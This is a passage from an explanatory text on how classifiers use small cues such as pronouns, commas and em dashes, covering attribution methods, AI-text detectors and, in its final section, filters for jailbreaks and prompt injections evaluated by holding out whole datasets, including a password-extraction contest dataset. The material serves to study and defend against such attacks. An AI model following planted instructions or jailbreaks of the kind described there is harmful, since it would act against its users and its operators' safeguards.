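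Bastings and colleagues created their own cues by inserting made-up tokens that determined the label into copies of real texts. They added these copies to three datasets, enlarging each by 20%. In the simplest version, one token meant positive and another negative. In the harder versions, a token counted only if a second one was also present, or the order of two tokens decided the label.

The researchers then checked that the model had learned the rule. On test texts where only the planted tokens determined the label, BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time. A BERT trained on the original data was right 50% of the time, so nothing else in these texts could have helped predict the label. A good importance score should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. They measured this with precision, the share of the top places filled by planted tokens, which would be 1 for a score that always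 ranked them first.

They compared four families of scores:

- Gradient length is the length of the vector of slopes for a token. For the slopes 0.3 and −0.1 in the first section's example, it is √(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.32.
- Gradient times input is the variant that gave 0.1 in the same example.
- Integrated gradients average the slopes along a path from a blank text to the real one, then multiply by the difference between the two.
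- LIME hides random sets of words many times over and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output.

The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and planted rule, with one of the better settings for each method. The LSTM is an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time.

| Score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
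| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

No score did well in every test. Gradient length was clearly the best for BERT but unreliable for the LSTM. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's components for BERT instead of taking its length, precision never exceeded 0.46. A method that finds a single planted token may miss a pair. For the LSTM on IMDB, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 with the simplest rule and 0.35 with one that required a second token.

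These planted tokens were easier to detect than commas because they occurred nowhere in the original data and completely determined the label, whereas commas occur in nearly every text and each one changes the probabilities only slightly. Importance scores may also shrink quickly when a cue weakens, as they did for "honestly" in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. In BERT, the word's average SHAP contribution towards five stars was 1.58, against about −0.01 for other words. When the researchers inserted "honestly" at four fifths of the original rates, its contribution fell to 0.53. The method still found the word, but the score for a cue as weak as the depression-related use of "I" might well be indistinguishable from the scores for other words.

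### SHAP and a model that anyone can inspect

Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers tested SHAP on real cues in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*. They used NELA-GT-2019, a collection of news articles from 260 outlets, in which each article's label comes from its outlet's rating. A logistic regression on sequences of one to three words, including stop words, was 83.8% accurate on randomly chosen articles and 74.5% accurate on articles from outlets absent from the training data. DistilBERT's accuracy fell further, from 91.3% to 75.4%. Both models had therefore learned something about particular outlets.

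The researchers then listed the logistic regression's 50 most important features twice, once by coefficient size and once by average absolute SHAP value across all articles. Only 18 features appear on both lists. Outlet names such as "breitbart", "cnn" and "ap" have large coefficients but are missing from the SHAP list. "Tass", a Russian news agency, is third by coefficient and 30th by SHAP. Of the 32 features only on the SHAP list, 20 are function words or combinations of them, including "the", which ranks 6,557th by coefficient. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP fails to show the bias towards outlets, highlights irrelevant features and may be unsuitable for text.

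But the two lists measure different things. In a linear model, a word's SHAP value is coefficient × (value − average). Suppose "tass" has a coefficient of 8 and occurs in 1% of articles, with a value of 0.2 in each. Its SHAP value is 1.58 in those articles and −0.016 in all the others, so its average size is only 0.03. If "the" has a coefficient of just 0.5 but its value typically differs from the average by 0.08, the average size of its SHAP value is 0.04, and it ranks above "tass". Averaging over all articles hides the large SHAP values that "tass" has where it occurs. Averaging over only the articles that contain a word makes a rare giveaway easier to find.

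The word "the" may still matter to this model. A small coefficient can shift many predictions slightly when the value it multiplies varies from article to article, and the coefficient list doesn't show this. Bašić and colleagues also found words that SHAP listed as the top reason for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another. The formula gives this result when one article uses a word more than average and the other uses it less, although they call it impossible.

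The comparison is still a useful warning, because a reader would have attributed the predictions to style and grammar from the SHAP list alone, but to outlet names from the coefficients alone. The drop in accuracy on new outlets was better evidence of a problem than either list.

### Cues that share the credit

Overlapping features make rankings even harder to interpret. The coefficient list for NELA-GT contains both "tass" and "tass the", and both "cnsnews" and "cnsnews com". If two features always had the same value, coefficients of 8 and 0, 4 and 4, or 10 and −2 would all give identical predictions. The pair an analyst sees depends on the training procedure. The usual penalty on squared coefficients favours 4 and 4, because 4² + 4² = 32 is less than 8² = 64. Each feature then looks half as important as the cue they share. With 10 and −2, the second feature would appear to count against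 the label it goes with.

Permutation importance can miss a cue entirely when several words share it. Suppose that "I", "me" and "my" occur in half of all texts, always together, and that a model predicts depression if at least two of the three are present. Shuffling any one of them changes no prediction, because the other two are still either both present or both absent, so all three have an importance of zero. Shuffling all three independently lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% on average.

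Real pronouns don't overlap so neatly, but they do tend to occur together, as do the comma, "which" and "and" in long sentences. A model may therefore use a group of such features even if each one has a low importance score. Shuffling or deleting the whole group is a better test, though a model retrained without it may use other features instead.

### Tracing an error back to the training data

The scores described so far highlight parts of the text that the model is classifying. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also examine the examples it learned from. In their method, training-feature attribution, the analyst starts with a text that the model classifies wrongly. The analyst searches for the training examples that most influenced this prediction, then for the tokens in those examples that account for the influence. Repeating this over many errors shows which tokens recur. Finally, the analyst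 changes these tokens in test texts to see whether the predictions change.

The researchers applied the method to a BERT model trained on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or harmless. After they excluded words from a hate speech lexicon, the most frequent tokens were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". The ordinary method of scoring only the misclassified tweets produced ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&", but not "!". The researchers then tested the effect of replacing tokens with a blank. This changed the predicted label in 1.8% of cases for a random token, 7.6% for "!", 12.1% for the full stop, 13.6% for "you" and 33.3% for "white".

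This is good evidence that the model used the exclamation mark. Calling the mark an artefact is a separate judgement, but a reasonable one here, since an insult is still an insult with a full stop at the end. The case of "you" is less clear because insults often address somebody. Hiding "you" in "you are trash" removes part of what makes it an insult, so some of the changed predictions may have been appropriate.

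Pezeshkpour and colleagues included pronouns in a small user study of cues planted in film reviews. For one cue, they left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. The other cues were first names or neutral adjectives. Nine graduate students who worked with similar models tried to discover the cue from ten misclassified reviews. They identified 47% of the planted cues with training-feature attribution, 32% with scores for the reviews themselves, and 4% when they saw influential training reviews without highlights. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but they missed more than half of the cues even with the best method. The method also requires test texts on which the artefact causes errors, and a random test set may contain hardly any.

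### When a comma stores the sentence before it

A comma can matter to a classifier because commas correlate with the label, whether that correlation is genuine signal or a dataset artefact. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT, GPT and Llama, a comma can also matter because the model stores other information at its position. A transformer starts with one vector for each token and revises the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, the vector at one position can take in information from other positions (only earlier ones in GPT and Llama). After a few layers, the vector at a full stop may contain much of the information from the preceding sentence.

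Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much context a single token's vectors contain by testing how well a second model, trained for the task, could reconstruct the preceding text from them. In all the models they examined, from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst.

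They also deleted small words and punctuation from the input of four language models and measured accuracy on two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong requires finding facts in long texts full of irrelevant material. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models.

| Deleted from the input | MMLU (%) | BABILong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3 | 38.7 |
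| Articles | 39.3 | 37.3 |
| Punctuation | 39.2 | 34.8 |
| Stop words | 35.1 | 32.9 |
| Stop words and punctuation | 34.1 | 31.6 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 38.0 | 34.2 |

The large accuracy losses from removing stop words are weak evidence that those words store information, because removing "not" from an exam question can reverse the correct answer. The last row is more informative. Razzhigaev and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to delete only stop words and punctuation that didn't affect the meaning, and accuracy still fell by 2.3 and 4.5 points. But GPT-4o may have misjudged some deletions, and text without these tokens is unlike what the tested models normally process. Both could lower accuracy even if the deleted tokens had stored nothing.

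Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, avoid this problem by leaving the text unchanged and altering the vectors inside the model. They trained three models to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" To test whether the punctuation vectors were necessary, they set the vectors of all full stops and question marks to zero at a particular layer and checked whether accuracy collapsed. To test whether those vectors were sufficient, they set every other vector to zero and checked whether accuracy stayed high.

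Punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers of GPT-2, a small model, in one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model, and in no layer of Google's Gemma. In GPT-2's later layers, the model could answer almost as well as before when only the vectors at the punctuation marks were kept. Part of the GPT-2 result may be due to position, since the prompt ended with a question mark and classifiers of this kind commonly take their answer from the final token. Another final token might have been just as necessary.

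Chauhan and colleagues also ran an experiment that is less open to this objection. They took the vector at the first full stop in one prompt, after "Ben is purple", and used it to replace the vector at the first full stop in another, after "Dave is nice". They then asked the model whether Ben was purple. If it answered as though it had been told so, the full stop must have carried the information. This worked in about 60% of cases at one early layer of DeepSeek and about 20% at the others. The effect also peaked at an early layer in GPT-2, but was almost absent in Gemma. Some models therefore seem to store information at punctuation marks, but the effect varies too much between models to assume that a finding for one holds for another.

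Hiding a comma could therefore change a classifier's prediction even if commas are equally common in both classes. In "The soup was cold, and we left", the vector at the comma might hold the information that the soup was cold. According to Chauhan and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues had already found that models gather information about sentiment at punctuation marks. Storage might also explain why punctuation marks made up ten of the 20 highest SHAP values for one news article that Bašić and colleagues classified with DistilBERT. They saw this pattern more often in articles that the model got wrong and suggest that it may indicate uncertainty, but they did not test either explanation.

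A simple first check is to compare how often and where commas appear in the two classes. If both are the same, a high score for the comma is unlikely to reflect a link with the label, and it becomes more plausible that the model stores information about the preceding words there. If they differ, an analyst can adapt the exchange of full stops by copying the vector at a comma in a complaint to a comma in a positive review. Both texts have a comma in that position, so if the prediction moves towards a complaint, the model must have been using what the vector held about the preceding words.

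## What do detectors of AI-written text learn from pronouns and punctuation?

A detector of AI-written text is a classifier that labels text by its source. The label "AI" is much broader than "Hamilton" or "Madison" because it covers many language models, which developers keep replacing and users can tell to write differently. A punctuation habit can therefore be a real trait of one model and still be missing from the next.

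### A detector for one kind of writer

One of the first highly accurate detectors relied on small cues. In *ChatGPT or academic scientist?*, Desaire, Chua and colleagues (2023) reduced each text to 20 features and reported "well over 99% accuracy". Scientists wrote longer paragraphs than ChatGPT and often used "but", "however" and "although". Scimex's *New tool can spot ChatGPT-generated academic science writing with over 99% accuracy* also lists punctuation as a cue, and reports 100% accuracy for whole articles and 92% for single paragraphs.

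The corpus was small. According to Science in the News' *New tool developed to spot artificial intelligence in academic writing*, the researchers trained the detector on 64 articles from the journal *Science* and 128 ChatGPT essays, and tested it on sets of 30 human and 60 ChatGPT texts. A perfect score on 30 human articles can't rule out that a detector wrongly flags 9.5% of them in general, because a detector with that error rate would still get all 30 right one time in twenty.

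All the human training articles also came from one journal, whose editors may have influenced the punctuation and the length of paragraphs. ChemistryViews reports that in a follow-up study later in 2023, the detector classified 92% to 98% of chemistry texts correctly, even when the prompt told ChatGPT to write like a chemist or to fool a detector, but got most newspaper articles by humans wrong. Desaire had not set out to build a general detector. She told Scientific American that by focusing on one type of paper, "we were really going after accuracy". The word "however" may be a good cue for distinguishing ChatGPT from chemists but a poor one for distinguishing it from journalists.

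*Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, a later study by the same group, used a detector trained on more varied data, including 1,000 human-written introductions from ten journals. The group estimated that 1% to 3% of papers contained undisclosed ChatGPT text. When so few papers contain it, even a low false positive rate can make many of a detector's flags wrong. If 20 of 1,000 papers contain ChatGPT text, and a detector catches all 20 but also flags 1% of the other 980, about a third of its roughly 30 flags will be wrong.

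### Pronouns and punctuation in three collections

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of the same cues across three collections. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, and much of its human writing comes from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. COLING is far larger and takes its human texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. Ghostbuster contains student essays, creative writing and news. The table gives the number of pronouns, stop words and punctuation marks per 100 words.

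| Per 100 words | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, human | 12.4 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| Pronouns, AI | 8.4 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Stop words, human | 46.9 | 42.5 | 43.7 |
| Stop words, AI | 41.7 | 42.9 | 40.3 |
| Punctuation marks, human | 19.0 | 17.8 | 18.5 |
| Punctuation marks, AI | 16.8 | 16.2 | 15.6 |

Pudasaini and colleagues report the pronoun figures themselves. The other figures are their average counts divided by their average number of words. This method gives long texts more weight, so the average rate per text may differ somewhat.

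People used more pronouns than the models in all three collections, but the gap varies from 4.0 points in PAN to 1.9 in Ghostbuster and 0.3 in COLING. The gap in stop words changes direction in COLING. The punctuation gap is steadier, between 1.6 and 2.9 marks per 100 words. That makes punctuation the more promising cue, although three collections is a small sample and the averages don't show how much individual texts vary.

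Genre could explain much of the difference in pronouns. Novels use "he" and "she" often, so if PAN's machine texts include less fiction than its human texts, part of the 4.0-point gap comes from genre. COLING's small gap could hide larger gaps within genres. If models used fewer pronouns than people in Reddit posts but more in scientific papers, the two differences would partly cancel out. Neither figure compares machine and human texts of the same kind.

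The punctuation count also combines marks with very different uses. It could be higher for human texts because people write more dialogue, which adds quotation marks, or more contractions, which add apostrophes, even if they use no more commas than the models. The count may also leave out the em dash, which many readers associate with AI. Pudasaini and colleagues counted "standard punctuation characters", and Python's usual list of these contains only marks found on an ordinary American keyboard.

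Their classifiers received the number of punctuation marks in each text, not the rate. In PAN, human texts contain 36% more marks than machine texts, but they are also 21% longer, so their rate is only 13% higher. A classifier could therefore use the punctuation count largely as a measure of length, unless it corrects for the word count, which it also receives.

### Moving the detectors to another collection

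The researchers started with 38 features, selected 30 for PAN and 30 for COLING, and trained four common types of classifier on each collection. The table gives each classifier's F1 score for detecting AI text, on a scale from 0 to 100. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by the widest margin it can. Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.

| Classifier | Tested on PAN, trained on PAN | Tested on PAN, trained on COLING | Tested on COLING, trained on PAN | Tested on COLING, trained on COLING |
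|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.34 | 78.05 | 76.59 | 76.79 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 78.56 | 67.23 | 78.53 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 79.95 | 74.86 | 80.25 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 82.84 | 76.53 | 75.50 |
| Always answer "AI" (no training) | about 78 | about 78 | about 77 | about 77 |

The last row gives the F1 score for always answering "AI", calculated as 2p/(1 + p), where *p* is the share of AI texts. In the COLING sample that Pudasaini and colleagues analysed in detail, *p* is 62.8%, so the score is 77. All four detectors trained on PAN score lower than that on COLING. They may still have some ability to separate the classes, because F1 doesn't count correctly identified human texts, but they would be no use for deciding whether a student had cheated.

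By the same comparison, the COLING detectors look much worse than their scores suggest. The random forest has the best F1 on COLING, 80.25, yet it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in the sample (74%) as AI-written. The SVM trained and tested on PAN flagged 6%. COLING is evidently difficult for these features even when the detectors are trained on it, so XGBoost's fall from 96.94 to 67.23 reflects both the change of collection and a harder task.

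Pudasaini and colleagues also tested the best detector from each collection on texts by three newer models. The PAN detector missed 23.25% of texts by GPT-5.2 but only 0.43% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, while the COLING detector missed 3.42% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18.40% of the Gemini texts. A low miss rate alone is weak evidence that a detector works, since a program that labelled every text as AI-written would miss none. But if one detector were simply stricter than the other, it would have missed fewer texts by both models. Since each missed fewer texts by a different model, the two detectors must have learned different cues, and the new models must differ in how much their texts show those cues.

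### Does a change in importance reveal an artefact?

The most important features by SHAP value also differed between the collections. The top feature in PAN was the diversity of parts of speech, while the top features in COLING were the number of paragraphs and how well the text compresses. Pudasaini and colleagues argue that the ranking would be the same everywhere if the detectors had found inherent properties of machine writing, and conclude that the detectors had learned patterns specific to each dataset.

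But a feature's ranking can change even if its relation to the label stays the same, because SHAP values depend on how much the feature varies as well as on its coefficient. Suppose the share of pronouns has a coefficient of 10 in two collections. If it typically lies 0.05 from the average in one collection and 0.01 in the other, its average importance is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. It could drop from first place to tenth even though its coefficient is the same in both.

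The leading feature in PAN also seems to have been a different quantity in the other collections. Pudasaini and colleagues define part-of-speech diversity as the entropy of the parts of speech in a text:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of words with part of speech *k*. Entropy is highest when all categories are equally common, and with 17 categories, a common number, it cannot exceed 4.1. The average entropy in PAN is 2.3 for human texts and 2.2 for machine texts, but it is about 12 in COLING and 13 in Ghostbuster. An entropy of 12 would require at least 4,096 parts of speech. The entropy of words is also suspicious. PAN's human texts contain 381 different words on average and COLING's only 109, so PAN should have the higher word entropy, but PAN's is 5.05 and COLING's is 5.90.

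Differences in how the features were calculated could explain some of the failures. If an XGBoost tree had learned from PAN that a diversity above 2.25 indicates a human writer, it would send every COLING text down the human branch, whatever its style. Recomputing the features the same way for all three collections would show how much of the drop remains.

Another result conflicts with the conclusion more directly. When Pudasaini and colleagues combined all four classifiers trained on PAN, the combination reached an average F1 of 94.61 on Ghostbuster, which they hadn't used for training or for choosing features. Always answering "AI" would score about 80 if all 6,000 texts counted. Something the classifiers learned from PAN therefore seems to transfer to other datasets. The SVM, which did best on PAN, scored only 64.0 on Ghostbuster by itself, so at least some of the other classifiers must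 have done far better there. Choosing the detector with the best in-domain score therefore meant choosing one that transferred poorly. The combination's score also needs checking, since the paper describes the method as an average of probabilities in one place and a majority vote in another.

The case that detectors learn an artefact is much stronger for the number of paragraphs. In COLING, the human texts that the random forest classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it mistook for AI-written text had a median of one. The program counts paragraphs by line breaks, which often disappear when somebody copies or stores a text. A student could therefore change an essay's classification just by pasting it into a form that removes line breaks.

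### Pairing each machine text with a human one

The three collections can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the genre. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing every machine text with a human one on the same topic. Its human texts comprise 3,000 from each of four genres: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models wrote a version of each text with each of six kinds of prompt. Some prompts gave only the title and length, while others included human examples or asked the model to criticize and revise its own draft.

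Before training, the researchers normalized the punctuation in the human texts and removed asterisks, hash signs and triple dashes from the machine texts. They don't report normalizing the machine texts' punctuation in general, so the cleaning may have created a difference between the classes.

The detectors were based on two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Accuracy was almost perfect when the genre, the generator and the prompt stayed the same. When detectors were trained on text from one prompt and tested on text from another, accuracy was lowest, at 80% to 89%, if one of the two prompts included three human examples. Accuracy was as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news, where guessing would give 50%. So matching topics within a genre did not produce detectors that worked in every genre.

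To find out which habits might explain these drops, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features. For each feature and each pair of training and test sets, they calculated a shift:

shift = (human − AI in training) − (human − AI in testing)

Suppose "it" makes up 1.2% of words in the human training texts and 0.8% in the machine ones, but 1.2% and 1.3% in the test texts. The human percentage minus the machine percentage is 0.4 points in training and −0.1 in testing, so the shift is 0.5 points. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the shift and the detector's accuracy over all pairs.

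When RoBERTa detectors were tested on new generators, the shift in the use of "it" had the strongest correlation with accuracy of the 80 features, 0.385. Squaring this gives 15%, the modest share of the variation in accuracy that the shift could account for. For DeBERTa the figure was 0.236. Xia and colleagues report absolute values, so it is unclear whether accuracy rose or fell as the shift increased. The method would also miss a pronoun if increases and decreases in its use reduced accuracy equally, because the two effects would cancel out.

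With 80 features, some correlations will look strong by chance, so the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, the same adjustment for many tests that Gardner and colleagues used for words. Across genres, no feature passed, but the researchers had far fewer pairs to compare across genres than across prompts, as the table shows. The third column estimates the correlation a feature needs to pass, assuming the pairs are independent.

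| What changes | Pairs | Correlation needed | "it", RoBERTa | "it", DeBERTa | "our", RoBERTa | "our", DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1,008 | 0.11 | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.113 | 0.004 |
| Generator | 196 | 0.24 | 0.385 | 0.236 | 0.063 | 0.007 |
| Genre | 112 | 0.32 | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.246 | 0.261 |

For RoBERTa, "our" passes across prompts (correlation 0.113) and "we" just passes (0.108). Across genres, "our" fails for both types of detector even though its correlations are more than twice as large. Xia and colleagues think the failures are probably caused by broad differences between genres rather than any single feature. They may be right, but the test was too weak to rule out a moderate role for one pronoun. "Our" would be a natural candidate, because scientists write about "our method" in abstracts and reporters rarely need the word.

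The experiment also doesn't show that the detectors used these pronouns, since the detectors processed whole texts and never received the 80 measurements. Prompts and generators that change the use of "it" will also change other features of the text. A test of the pronoun itself would have to change only that word in the texts.

### Why would a detector accuse an encyclopedia writer?

Detectors can be especially prone to flagging formal human writing as AI-written. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained a RoBERTa detector on a varied collection called artem9k. It flagged one of 1,199 human-written news articles as AI-written, but 339 of 2,000 (16.95%) human-written introductions to Wikipedia articles.

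They suggest that encyclopedia prose has little "burstiness", meaning its sentences vary little in length and complexity, but they didn't measure this. They calculated SHAP values for one introduction that the detector had wrongly flagged as AI-written. The word "an" was among those that contributed most to the AI label, level with "John" and "original". One text isn't enough to show that the detector generally mistakes articles like "an" or other function words for signs of AI writing.

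Another possible explanation is the composition of the training data. Morloher and colleagues describe the human part of artem9k as Reddit posts, other web text and answers to questions. If those texts are mostly informal, a detector trained on them will associate formality with the AI label and mistake careful human writing for machine text. The 16.95% depends only on human texts, so it cannot be due to the Wikipedia test's use of machine texts from GPT-3 Curie, a much older model than those used in the news test.

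In the news test, the function word "if" did stand out across many texts. Morloher and colleagues averaged SHAP values over 50 correctly detected articles and found high scores for "If", "interested" and "questions". They trace these words to closing offers of help, such as "If you are interested, please reach out", and attribute the offers to the way developers train models to be helpful. But their prompt told the models to write as local reporters for a neighbourhood app, while the human articles were national news from HuffPost. A human reporter with the same assignment might also have ended with such an offer. Giving human writers the same prompt would show whether the "if" comes from the models or from the assignment.

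Punctuation might explain another result, though nobody has tested this. Morloher and colleagues also trained RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT on HC3 Plus, an extension of the HC3 collection. On the same 1,199 human news articles, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 520 as machine-written and DistilBERT flagged one. Many human answers in HC3 have an extra space before punctuation marks, which RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves and DistilBERT's discards. If those spaces remained in HC3 Plus, RoBERTa could have learned to treat a full stop with no space before it as a sign of machine text, which DistilBERT could not have done. Retraining RoBERTa without the extra spaces would show whether they caused the false alarms.

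### The em dash across models and prompts

The em dash is the best-known supposed sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve language models for essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, while two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so at least one person used em dashes at a higher rate than any of the models.

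A newer model from the same company can use fewer em dashes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used only 1.43 per 1,000 words, which is fewer on average than the human essays. A detector that had learned to separate GPT-4.1 from these essays would still treat dashes as evidence of a machine. Freeburg reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged adjusting the rate in response to users' preferences.

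Users can also change how often a model uses em dashes. In a second experiment, Freeburg asked four models to avoid markdown, the typed symbols that many programs turn into headings, lists and bold text. He then repeated the request with an explicit ban on em dashes. The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
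| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using the dash under a prompt that didn't mention it, whereas GPT-4.1 kept using it when told not to. The exact rates are uncertain because each model was tested on only about ten topics. For example, GPT-5.4's unrestricted rate was 1.43 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. But the differences between the extremes are far larger than this uncertainty. Freeburg tested the models in February and March 2026, so his results don't cover later models.

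Freeburg believes that language models' use of em dashes comes from markdown in the training data, where dashes often separate parts of a document, and that later training strengthens or suppresses it. His evidence for the first step is thin, because it rests on four em dashes that a Llama model produced in 8,186 words before that later training. The model produced none afterwards. Freeburg admits that the theory is hard to refute, because it can explain both a high rate and a low one. The measured differences between models do not depend on the theory.

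GPT-4.1 really does produce these em dashes, so they are not an artefact of data collection. They help show whether GPT-4.1 wrote a text under an ordinary prompt. Other models don't produce them, so they aren't a sign of machine writing in general, and they become a shortcut when GPT-4.1 is used to represent all AI in the training data.

### The em dash in published writing

The habit is nevertheless common enough to show up in large bodies of text. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined 69,632 medical preprints posted on medRxiv between 2020 and 2025. He fixed the analysis in advance and recorded whether each paper's discussion section contained an em dash. The share that did was 4.23% before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 11.58% afterwards. The annual share stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025, and was 20.89% in the first four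 months of 2026. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that em dashes also became more common in US Congress press releases between 2021 and 2025.

Czuma checked his result in two ways. He split the papers from before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date in June 2021 and found almost no change, which counts against the idea that a fashion had already begun. He also looked at acknowledgements and statements about data, which authors have little reason to polish with a language model, and found essentially no increase. A change in medRxiv's software would presumably have affected those sections too. Language models are the most likely cause, though the study can't prove it, and some authors may have picked up the habit from reading machine-written prose.

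Czuma warns against using the em dash to judge individual papers. If human habits had stayed the same, about 4.2% of the 2025 papers would have contained one without help from a model, which is about a fifth of the 20.3% that did. Treating the dash as proof would wrongly accuse all those authors, and it would miss every author whose model didn't use one or who deleted it.

Czuma used medRxiv because a preliminary search of PubMed, the largest online collection of medical publications, had found no em dashes. A check showed that PubMed preserves typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts. If a detector were trained on human abstracts from PubMed and abstracts taken directly from GPT-4.1, almost all the dashes in its training data would be in the machine-written abstracts. GPT-4.1's real habit of using dashes would add to this imbalance, but it would exist even if people used them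 just as often, because PubMed's processing would have removed dashes only from the human abstracts. The detector would then be likely to flag human authors whose text still contained dashes.

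## Does the cue survive when a whole dataset is held out?

A detector that relies on PubMed's missing dashes will do well on any test set that PubMed has processed in the same way. Testing it on one other collection is better, as the transfer results for AI-text detectors showed, but the outcome depends on which collection the researchers choose. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is more systematic. Researchers gather many datasets for the same task and test on each in turn after training on the others.

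Security researchers have recently applied this method to filters, which are classifiers meant to catch malicious prompts before a language model acts on them. A prompt is the text the model receives. Some malicious prompts are open requests for something harmful. Others are jailbreaks, which are meant to get the model to ignore its safety rules, for instance through role play. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model has to process, such as an email.

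The people who build these datasets often label prompts by their source, even though whether a prompt is malicious depends on what it asks for. For example, they label ordinary office emails as harmless and every entry in a password-stealing contest as an attack.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

An invented example shows the procedure. Collection A has 100 malicious emails with hidden instructions, and 90 contain a colon because they begin with a subject line. Collection B has 100 malicious chat messages, 20 with a colon, and 100 harmless ones, 30 with a colon. Collection C has 100 harmless questions, 20 with a colon. The classifier's only input is whether a prompt contains a colon, and training gives both classes equal weight.

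Across all three collections, 55% of the malicious prompts and 25% of the harmless ones have a colon, so the classifier learns that a colon means an attack. On new prompts from the same collections, it would be right about 65% of the time. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation instead trains three classifiers:

1. Leave out A and train on B and C. There, 20% of malicious and 25% of harmless prompts have a colon, so the classifier learns that a colon means a harmless prompt. It gets only 10 of A's 100 emails right.
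2. Leave out B and train on A and C. A colon now means an attack, and the classifier gets 90 of B's 200 messages right.
3. Leave out C and train on A and B. A colon still means an attack, and the classifier gets 80 of C's 100 questions right.

Each prompt now has one prediction, from a classifier trained without its collection. Of the 400 predictions, 180 (45%) are right, which is worse than guessing. The colon was useful only because A's emails have subject lines.

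### When the source gives away the label

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper by an employee of the security firm Zenity, applied this procedure to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for the test, which left 17. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones.

Any cue that identifies one of these eleven datasets also gives the label. Mosscap, for example, contains about 10,000 attempts to make a model reveal a password. Fomin put the same message before every attempt, giving the model the password and ordering it to keep the password secret. A classifier that recognizes this message can label the attempt malicious without using the attacker's words. Similarly, a classifier can label Enron emails harmless by recognizing their layout, because that dataset contains only harmless office mail.

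Based on the dataset sizes in the paper, a classifier that only recognized which dataset each prompt came from, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

 

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that a filter uses the source, because the filter could rely on what the prompts ask for instead.

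Fomin's filter was a logistic regression on a vector from inside Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, taken at the marker that ends the user's message. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which splits each dataset between training and testing, and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. The chance that the filter rates a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For filters built on three other language models, the area under the curve fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

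Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on the same source with and without that source in the training data.

| Dataset | Malicious (%) | Accuracy, dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, dataset left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
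| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The largest drop is on Jayavibhav, where half of the prompts are malicious. Knowing that a prompt comes from this dataset doesn't help predict its label, so single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation. A mixed dataset may have its own patterns that correlate with the label, for instance if its attacks and harmless prompts came from different sources.

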